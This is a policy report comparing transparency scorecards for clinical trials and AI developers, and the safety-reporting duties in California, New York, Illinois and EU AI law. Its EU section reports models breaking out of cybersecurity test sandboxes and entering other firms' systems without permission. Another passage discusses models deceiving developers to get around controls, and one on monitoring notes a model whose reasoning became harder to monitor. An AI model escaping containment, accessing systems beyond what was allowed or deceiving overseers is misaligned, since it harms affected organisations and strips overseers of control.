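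In January 2019 the chair of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee wrote to more than fifty universities and other public bodies. The chair asked them to post their missing results by the summer and warned that those that persistently failed to do so would have to explain themselves at a public hearing. According to the Bennett Institute (2019), every letter to a university included a link to that university's page on the European tracker.

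*Improving clinical trial transparency at UK universities* (Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues, 2022) tracks 20 universities. On average, they had posted 29% of their due trial results in October 2018 and 91% in June 2021. By then, five had posted all their due results, and none had posted less than 70%.

The 29% makes the starting point look worse than it was, because it gives every university the same weight. Dundee, which had reported 50 of its 61 due trials in 2018, counts no more than Liverpool, which had reported none of one. Adding up the trials gives a different picture:

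| | October 2018 | June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials due | 232 | 796 |
| Trials with results | 119 | 737 |
| Share with results, all trials pooled | 51% | 93% |
| Average of the universities' own rates | 29% | 91% |

The improvement is large on either measure, and the number of trials with results rose more than sixfold. The number of due trials also more than tripled. The tracker counts a trial as due only after its sponsor has marked it as completed, so part of this increase probably came from universities correcting old entries.

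It is harder to tell how much of this the ranking caused. Keestra and colleagues compare the British universities with 26 major European research institutions, which had reported only 28% of their due trials. The European tracker covered those institutions too, but the British Parliament had not sent them letters. The American tracker has also been public since 2018, yet on-time reporting in the US barely changed between 2019 and 2022. Rankings alone seem to have done little, and the British ranking probably worked because a committee with the power to summon university leaders used it.

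The same universities did much worse on the American registry, where they were under no comparable pressure. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found results for 10% of due trials. The US reporting law covered almost none of those trials, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the letters from that of a legal duty.

Campaigners also deserve some of the credit. TranspariMED's *Why British universities are now racing to post their clinical trial results* (2019) describes reports on individual universities and regular emails to more than 90,000 supporters of AllTrials, a campaign for trial reporting. Some of the improvement may have come before the letters. A witness from AllTrials told the committee, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that university trials were about 60% compliant in January 2019. That is higher than the pooled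 figure for October, but the two figures cover different universities.

Few patients choose a university hospital for its record of posting trial results, so the universities must have responded mainly out of concern for their reputations and fear of the hearing. They also knew exactly how to improve a poor score, because each missing result belonged to a named trial and someone could upload it.

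The universities' written policies on trial reporting improved less than their actual reporting. Keestra and colleagues scored the policies out of 7, and the average rose from 2.8 to 4.6. Southampton's policy scored 0 in both years, although the university had reported seven of its eight due trials by 2021. Universities therefore seem to have put much of their effort into clearing a backlog. Since Brexit, British sponsors can no longer register new trials on the EU register, so it can't be used to check whether universities would have kept up the improvement.

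### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The closest equivalent in AI is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities launched in October 2023. It scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their main model, with one point per indicator. The indicators cover how the developer built the model (including its training data and computing power), the model itself, and how people use it.

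| Edition | Developers scored | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers searched public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Every developer filed a report |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven developers filed reports, and the researchers compiled the other six |

In 2025, scores ranged from 14 for xAI and the image company Midjourney to 95 for IBM. The researchers do not appear to have published a 2026 edition.

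#### Why scores rose in 2024

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 indicators as the first edition, so easier questions can't explain the 21-point rise in scores. The main change was that the researchers asked companies to file reports. Companies published new information on 16.6 indicators on average, which accounted for much of the increase (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

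Some of these points were easy to earn. Several companies just confirmed that they had not paid people to create training data. Others revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their models, which is more useful. In both cases, the scorecard made new information public. Answering 100 questions also makes a company notice its gaps, which it might never do if an outsider only searched its website.

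#### Why scores fell in 2025

Most of the 17-point fall came from a change in which companies the researchers scored. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell only six points, from about 55 in 2024 to 49 in 2025. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged under 22, and the 2025 edition left out some of the highest scorers of 2024.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also made high scores harder to get by adding new indicators and setting stricter criteria for several old ones. One new indicator covers how far a model's training data overlap with the questions used to test it, and no company disclosed this adequately. A company that published the same facts in both years could therefore have lost points.

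Six companies have appeared in all three editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |

Harder indicators probably don't explain all of Meta's fall. Amazon lost two points and Google lost six on the same indicators, while Meta lost 29, even though it filed a report in both years. Mistral, a French developer, fell even further, from 55 to 18. It filed a report in 2024 but not in 2025, so it may have lost some points because the researchers couldn't find information elsewhere that a report would have supplied.

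A voluntary index can lead companies to disclose more one year, but it cannot require them to do so again the next. In the clearest case, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model in 2024 but none of them in 2025, though it still scored well. Companies also became less willing to take part. Of those the researchers contacted, 74% agreed to file a report in 2024 and 30% in 2025, and Anthropic was among those that stopped.

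#### Why the largest developers are in the middle

Five of the companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models. All five scored between 31 and 46, well below the top three companies and well above the bottom three. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a particularly low ranking but gain little from a high one.

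This is what one would expect if companies disclosed mainly to avoid embarrassment, since each would have to do only slightly better than the worst. But the five companies also compete for the same customers and have similar technical secrets, so they might have disclosed similar amounts without any index.

Pressure from customers may better explain the highest scores. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68, while the other nine averaged 29. Business customers often have lawyers and security staff who ask where a model's training data came from, and a developer that has already written answers for them loses little by publishing those answers. Amazon scored only 39, so selling to businesses does not guarantee a high score.

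### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on how safely they behave and what they disclose. For the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, the institute collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a 35-question survey, with a cutoff of 3 June. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators across six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades.

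| Company | Overall grade | Score (A+ is 4.3) | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D- | No |

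Letter grades can exaggerate small differences. OpenAI missed a C+, which starts at 2.3, by 0.02 points and received the same grade as Google DeepMind, which scored 0.27 points lower than OpenAI.

Every company that answered the survey finished above every company that didn't. Answering gives the experts more information to credit and is itself one of the indicators. More careful companies may also be more willing to answer, so the pattern doesn't prove that answering raises a grade. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. A company could therefore lose credit for disagreeing with the institute on policy, even if it disclosed everything about its models.

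#### Has the index led to new disclosure?

The survey answers are the clearest example of disclosure that the index has produced, because the institute publishes them. Google has no public whistleblowing policy, for example, but it described its internal rules in the survey. The institute scored those rules 5.6 out of 10, almost the same as the published policies of Anthropic (5.7) and OpenAI (5.4). Meta described in its answers a planned system for staff to report breaches of its safety framework anonymously.

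Participation has not grown, however. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that five of eight companies answered the survey for the previous edition. In 2026, five of nine did, with Meta joining and xAI dropping out. xAI did not reply despite the threat of a lower grade, and it fell from fourth place to seventh, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth.

The index may have influenced Anthropic's decision to publish its whistleblowing policy. The previous edition (Future of Life Institute, 2025) recorded that Anthropic had no public policy but planned to share more soon. Anthropic published one within weeks, in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) notes that the policy covers only breaches of the company's safety framework.

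The timing fits, so the index may have contributed, but nobody can say how much because companies were also under other pressure. AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, had been campaigning for such policies since July. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes how AIWI lobbied companies in public and in private. AIWI also helped the institute assess the policies, so the campaign and the index were partly the work of the same people. A Californian law that protects AI whistleblowers was also about to take effect. By July 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a policy, and OpenAI had done so in 2024 after a public row over its restrictive agreements with departing staff.

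The institute acknowledges it has trouble telling a company that behaves badly from one that discloses little. It also keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how closely the seven experts agreed.

### When scorers disagree

A scorecard puts less pressure on a company if another scorecard gives it a good mark. Investors have faced this problem for years with ESG ratings, which condense a company's record into a single score.

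*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the scores of six leading ESG raters. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 0 means the scores are unrelated and 1 means they move perfectly together. Credit ratings from the two largest agencies have a correlation above 0.9. A company that improves its record may therefore raise its score with one ESG rater but not with another.

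The researchers split the disagreement into three parts:

| Source of disagreement | Meaning | Share of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Raters assess the same subject with different indicators | 56% |
| Scope | Raters cover different subjects | 38% |
| Weight | Raters differ on how much each subject matters | 6% |

Two sustainability raters may both cover how a company treats its workers but measure it differently, one by staff turnover and the other by the number of lawsuits. If only one of them also considers lobbying, they differ in scope. If raters only weight the categories differently, an investor can fairly easily correct for this by applying new weights to the same data. Differences in measurement are much harder to correct because the underlying data differ. Berg and colleagues found that raters who thought well of a company overall tended to score it well in individual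 categories, which makes the category scores less informative than they look. The same could happen in the AI Safety Index, where experts use their own judgement to grade whole areas.

*Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2022) found that ESG raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. For example, if a company says nothing about workplace injuries, all the raters might give it the same low default score. If it then reports two injuries per 100 workers, one rater may compare this with the industry average, another with the previous year and a third with a target of zero, and their scores may differ as a result. The study shows an association, and companies that disclose a lot may also be larger and harder to judge. But it suggests that longer system cards alone won't make AI scorers agree.

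#### How xAI scored both 80% and 14

AI developers' scores can differ even more widely between scorecards. In December 2025, xAI scored about 80% in the *AI Transparency Atlas* and 14 out of 100 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

The Atlas and the index covered different topics and weighted them differently. The Atlas gave 45% of its weight to safety evaluation and critical risks. In the index, ten of the 100 indicators covered the model's risks and the steps taken to reduce them, while 34 covered the data, computing power and other resources used to build it. A developer that described its safety tests but kept its training data secret would do much better in the Atlas than in the index.

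The Atlas and the index also measured disclosure differently. Language models scored disclosures for the Atlas, while people reviewed the evidence for the index and had no report from xAI to work from.

Finally, the two assessments probably covered different models. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Grok 3 as the model scored for xAI. The Atlas examined documents for the newer Grok 4.1, and by then xAI had started publishing model cards for the Grok 4 series.

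Like xAI, Anthropic received about 80% in the Atlas, but it scored 46 in the index, a gap of 34 points. The index seems to be much stricter overall, which could account for around half of xAI's 66-point gap. The rest must come from something more specific to xAI, such as the older model or what the company chose to keep secret. Whatever the cause, xAI could truthfully advertise its 80% in the Atlas without mentioning its 14 in the index.

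### Improving the score without improving the record

An organisation can also raise its score by changing what the scorer sees. The best-known example comes from New York and Pennsylvania, which in the early 1990s began publishing the death rates of heart bypass patients for each hospital and surgeon. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but doctors can often see signs of frailty that the records don't capture.

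Suppose a hospital operates on 80 ordinary patients, each with a 2% risk of dying, and 20 frail ones, each with a 10% risk. It can expect 1.6 deaths in the first group and 2 in the second, a death rate of 3.6%. If it replaces the frail patients with 20 more ordinary ones, its expected death rate falls to 2%, although its surgeons are no better. Adjusting for risk removes this advantage only if the records show which patients were frail.

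Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested whether hospitals responded in this way. They compared elderly heart patients in the two states with similar patients elsewhere, before and after the report cards appeared. After publication, surgeons performed more bypass operations, but on healthier patients. Because this selection could distort the results, the researchers also followed heart attack patients whether or not they had surgery. Treatment became more expensive and, on the whole, patients' health outcomes worsened, especially among the sickest.

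The report cards also improved the matching of patients to hospitals. The researchers limited their conclusion to the short run, and hospitals may have learned more from the figures later. But someone who saw only the published death rates could have concluded that care was improving when the sickest patients were doing worse.

AI developers can choose their own safety tests, so a scorecard that gives a point for every published test would reward them for choosing easy ones. Scorers could limit this by specifying the tests and the test setup themselves.

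Even a simple count of missing reports leaves some room for gaming. TrialsTracker can't list a trial as overdue if its sponsor never marks it as completed. The study of thirty British universities' trials on the American registry found 687 with inconsistent entries, such as trials still listed as ongoing after their completion date. Most were probably due to neglect, but they affect the score in the same way as deliberate evasion. The researchers counted these trials separately so that a university could not hide them by leaving its records out of date.

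## What do AI laws now require developers to report, and in what form?

Answering a scorecard's questions is voluntary, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have laws that require developers of the most powerful models to report on safety. None of these laws requires developers to run the same safety tests or to report the results in the same way.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois enacted its own law in July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that developers must file a statement with the state from January 2027, and must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor starting a year later. The EU's AI Act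 has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce those rules until 2 August 2026.

### The duties side by side

The three state laws cover "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The table shows what a large developer must report. Its state entries come from the legal texts, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the RAISE Act as published by the New York State Senate, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

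| Law and maximum penalty | Report | Where it goes and when | Set fields or free text? | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: $1 million per violation | Safety framework | Company website; yearly review | Free text on ten topics | Yes, with redactions |
| | Transparency report on a model | Company website, by the release date | Seven short basic items, then free-text summaries of risk | Yes, with redactions |
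| | Risks from the company's own use of its models | State emergency office, normally every three months | Free text | No |
| | Critical safety incident | State emergency office, within 15 days | Four set items, mostly answered in words | Only anonymised totals |
| New York: $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The same four reports | As in California, but to a new state office, and within 72 hours for incidents | As in California, but the framework must be "in detail" | As in California |
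| | Disclosure statement | The new office, every two years | Set form on ownership and contacts | At least a list of who has filed |
| Illinois: $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The same four reports | As in California, but within 72 hours for incidents | As in California, but with machine-readable risk summaries | As in California |
| | Disclosure statement | State emergency agency, every year | Set form on ownership and contacts | Not specified for the statement itself |
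| | Outside audit of compliance | Company website, within 30 days of receipt | Free text on seven subjects | Yes, with redactions |
| EU: 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Model Documentation Form | AI Office on request; parts go to businesses that build on the model | Set fields | Not required |
| | Safety and Security Model Report | AI Office, normally by the release date | Free text under set headings | A summary, only where needed to assess or reduce risk |
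| | Summary of training data | Public, by the release date | Official template | Yes |

The fixed fields mostly cover the company or basic facts about a model. On New York's form, developers will list the address of each office they have in the state and, if they are private companies, the owners of 5% or more. Developers use a free-text summary to report how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

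California's SB 53 standardises very little, although the legislature wrote in the bill's opening findings that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part and what else it did to follow its framework. The law does not name a test or require any details of the test setup. A system card that covers the listed items counts as compliance, so a developer that already published full cards could carry on much as before. The deadline is a bigger change. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before publishing its card, which would now break the law if the model was above the threshold.

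Illinois requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims", but the act does not prescribe a common set of labels. If one developer reported "refusal rate: 98%" and another reported "harmful compliance: low", software could open both files but could not compare the results.

Illinois goes further by requiring an audit, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state to do so. The auditor must say whether the developer substantially complied with the law, assess its internal controls, and describe the audit's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest. Evaluators' reports have often left out these facts. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the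 auditor, as polluting factories did in Gujarat before the reform there. The audit covers compliance with the law and the developer's own framework, but not the choice of tests.

#### The EU's two forms

The Model Documentation Form and the Safety and Security Model Report come from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing the Code is voluntary and gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so even the Code's common format does not cover every large developer.

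The documentation form is the closest thing in AI to a registry entry. It has boxes for the model's architecture, size, licence, training data, computing power and energy use, and it marks which answers are for regulators and which are for businesses that build on the model. It has no box for the results of dangerous capability tests, which go in the Model Report. That report is required only for models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. In it, the developer must describe the model, explain how it identified and tested for each risk, justify its decision to release the model, and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. None of the three companies' reports stated such conditions when Reed and colleagues scored them in 2025.

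The Model Report could therefore be more informative than a system card, but it goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The public may get a summary with sensitive material removed. This resembles the American system for medical devices, in which a detailed private file did little to improve the public version.

#### Small fines and one gap

The 2026 amendment cut New York's maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Illinois chose the same lower amounts, and only its attorney general can enforce them (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for counting as large, California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of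 revenue. The EU's 3% would be 15 times as much and, unlike California's cap, rises with revenue.

California's fines also apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trained a frontier model must publish the seven basic items, such as the release date and intended uses, but the law sets no fine if it doesn't.

### Trusting developers and verifying what they report

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Regulating AI too early may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence. Public bodies then verify what the companies report, and legislators use the evidence to write better rules later. Some contributors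 to the report have a stake in this approach. One writer now works for the California office that receives the companies' reports, another works for Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. A developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but the law doesn't require it to use any. The state office that receives summaries and incident reports has no express power to test a model or demand the data behind a summary. The law does protect employees who report violations or serious dangers, and this may turn out to be its best check on what companies write.

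Singer and colleagues identify several choices that California must make early, including which companies to cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be and how to sort information about incidents.

The level of detail matters because a large developer can be liable for breaking its own framework, and a vague framework is hard to break. Suppose Company A promises to run 500 biology questions before each release, while Company B promises "appropriate testing". If both run 300 questions, A has broken its framework and could have to pay up to $1 million, while B has probably done nothing wrong. Without a minimum level of detail, a developer can lower its risk of a penalty by making a less informative promise. If the law required more detail, A could still replace an outdated test, since a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

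New York is better able to set such a minimum. Its law requires frameworks to be detailed and lets the new office consider further reporting requirements, which could include fixed fields for test results. A New York State Senate bill would require the office to adopt minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. Another Senate bill would require a yearly outside report on whether a developer had followed its framework, and on where the framework needed to be clearer and more detailed for anyone to tell.

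California's incident report form has four items: the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's own use of the model. The law sets only the form's minimum contents, so the state could add the model version and a severity scale. Without them, staff will have to rank events from descriptions that each company words differently.

### What developers have filed so far

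The clearest new document is Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, from December 2025. Zhu notes that Anthropic promises in it to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update. The wording follows SB 53 almost exactly. But the law does not require companies to keep old versions online, so Anthropic was free to withdraw the earlier ones.

OpenAI published both of its autumn system cards on time, as SB 53 requires, after publishing one card late and failing to publish another in 2025. The law may have caused the improvement, but two releases from one company are weak evidence.

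Outsiders can't see whether developers have sent California their quarterly summaries, because the law exempts these from public records requests. California also doesn't have to publish a list of who has filed, so nobody can build an equivalent of TrialsTracker for these reports. The state's first yearly report on incidents, due from January 2027, will contain only anonymised totals, so readers won't know how many incidents each company had.

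As far as is publicly known, California has not penalised anyone under SB 53. The law is less than a year old, so this could mean that developers have complied or that cases take time. But the FDA's unused power to fine trial sponsors is a reason not to assume that penalties will follow. New York and Illinois cannot have penalised anyone yet.

### The EU's first cases

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, run its own evaluations of their models and request corrective measures. Its first known cases concern incidents rather than incomplete reports. According to a Chinese news report, 第一财经's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed during the summer that models had broken out of cybersecurity test environments, reached the public internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. In October the AI Office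 asked both companies for more information.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that the European Commission was still studying the two companies' replies. Formal investigations could open before the end of the month. The organisations affected included Hugging Face and three other firms. The Commission has not announced a fine against OpenAI or Anthropic.

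The EU may have trouble showing that its AI Act applies when an unreleased model hacks another company during a test. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the law's reach, and some argue that its research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, a developer would have to give the EU a detailed report on a model it sells but might not have to report anything about the unreleased model.

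California's SB 53 might not have required a report on these incidents either. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model that breaks into another firm's computers and injures nobody could easily fall outside this definition. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed incidents that the law may not have required them to report, which supports the case for a broader definition.

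### Enforcing definitions that developers wrote

The AI Office can obtain far more evidence than the American states, but it still needs a standard to judge that evidence against. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the Office is largely enforcing definitions that developers wrote. The Code of Practice lists the stages at which a developer must disclose something, such as identifying risks or deciding which risks are acceptable. It leaves the developer to decide what is relevant and how to describe it, so a company can meet the requirements while disclosing little.

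Her best example is from the GPT-6 Astra system card. When the model refused a task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. This is a cautious choice for a dangerous ability, and OpenAI disclosed it, but it can change the result a great deal. If a model completes 60 of 100 tasks, fails 20 and refuses 20, it scores 80% when refusals count as successes and 60% when they count as failures.

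| How the developer treats refusals | Score |
|---|---|
| As successes | 80% |
| Leaves them out | 75% (60 of 80) |
| As failures | 60% |

If a developer's threshold for extra safeguards is 70%, the same model is above it under two of these rules and below it under the third. A regulator that accepts each company's own rule and threshold can check only whether the company applied them consistently.

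Martino Lena also points to decisions that no measurement can settle. For example, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor but released the model anyway, relying mainly on its alignment. OpenAI had to decide how much loss of monitoring was acceptable. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the steps at which developers make such judgements. Each developer would record what it decided at each step and on what principle, but would remain free to make its own decisions.

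Such a list would work like a set of mandatory fields in which developers record their decisions. Readers would see that one company counts refusals as successes and another leaves them out, and could adjust for the difference. But the scores would be comparable only if developers also reported the underlying counts, such as 60 completed, 20 failed and 20 refused. Martino Lena also understates one of the Office's powers. If the Office runs its own evaluations, it can apply one rule to every model and depend much less on developers' definitions.

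The American laws have the same weakness. SB 53 requires a developer to describe the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous abilities, but lets the developer choose them. A developer can be fined if it ignores a threshold it has set, but the law has no penalty for setting one too high.

### Most Claude models may fall below the threshold

All of the state duties depend on whether a model counts as a frontier model. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made the same point and added that people often overestimate how much computing power the company's models need.

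The statutes count the computing operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for the first stage of training and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The total is 9 × 10²⁵, so the model is exempt. If the developer later uses another 2 × 10²⁵ to improve it, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the statutes apply.

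Anthropic has clarified that its figures include the later stages, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Without those stages, the figures could have been misleading. If the figures are accurate, most of the Claude models released in 2026 are not frontier models under any of the three state laws.

Anthropic itself is probably still covered, because a company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, even one model above the threshold. A commenter in the same discussion thought Anthropic's statement was consistent with Mythos and Fable being above the threshold, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. If this outsider's guess is right, Anthropic must have a framework and report on those models.

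Anthropic's duties do not extend to its smaller models. SB 53 requires a transparency report only for a new or substantially modified frontier model. Its duties to report incidents and summarise internal risks also cover only frontier models, as does its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a model. Anthropic could therefore lawfully release a model below the threshold with no system card. It has continued to publish long cards voluntarily, so readers lose little for now. A competitor whose models all stay below 10²⁶ training operations would be a larger problem. It would not be a frontier developer and would have no duties under the state laws, even if its models were among the most capable in the world.

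The EU's rules cover more models. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Commission can also designate models trained with less compute. The invented model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would be exempt in California but presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU.

A developer can estimate a model's training compute in advance, so a compute threshold lets it learn whether the law applies without waiting for a disputed test result. But outsiders can't check the figure, and the threshold covers fewer of the best models as training becomes more efficient. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions, considering how simple they are and whether outsiders can verify them. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would match Europe's, but that threshold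 would also eventually cover fewer of the best models. A more durable rule would require any company with one frontier model to report on all its major releases. New York and Illinois copied California's definition, so each would have to make any change separately.

### A federal standard?

There is no federal equivalent of these laws, and the White House has opposed a separate rule in every state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". Lawyers disagree about how much the state laws differ. Levi and colleagues call them an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's note on Illinois describes them as largely harmonised and, in effect, already a national standard.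 The laws require almost identical core reports and differ mainly in their incident deadlines and the Illinois audit.

California and New York can accept a federal rule on incident reporting in place of their own if it is at least as strict. Illinois will do so only if the federal rule also requires independent audits.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined one possible federal law in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing and would place evaluators inside the leading companies. In an earlier essay, Anthropic had already committed to accepting such evaluators. Supporters of this approach want outsiders to check the evidence before a company releases a dangerous model. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. For example, if a federal reporting form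 listed the tests that Anthropic already runs, its competitors would have to make most of the changes. But a law that required risk assessments without a common form would leave them as hard to compare as today's system cards.

The best argument against a detailed form is that it could lock in immature tests. Singer and colleagues warn that premature rules can entrench ineffective policies, and Martino Lena considers fixed safety standards overly optimistic while the technology is changing so fast. Developers required to keep running an outdated test might also spend less on finding a better one.

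This is a good reason not to name a test in a statute, but a much weaker reason to leave out fields for the test setup and the treatment of refusals, because readers need those facts whichever test a developer runs. Legislators could put these fields in the law and let a regulator choose a few shared tests, with each requirement expiring on a set date unless the regulator renews it.
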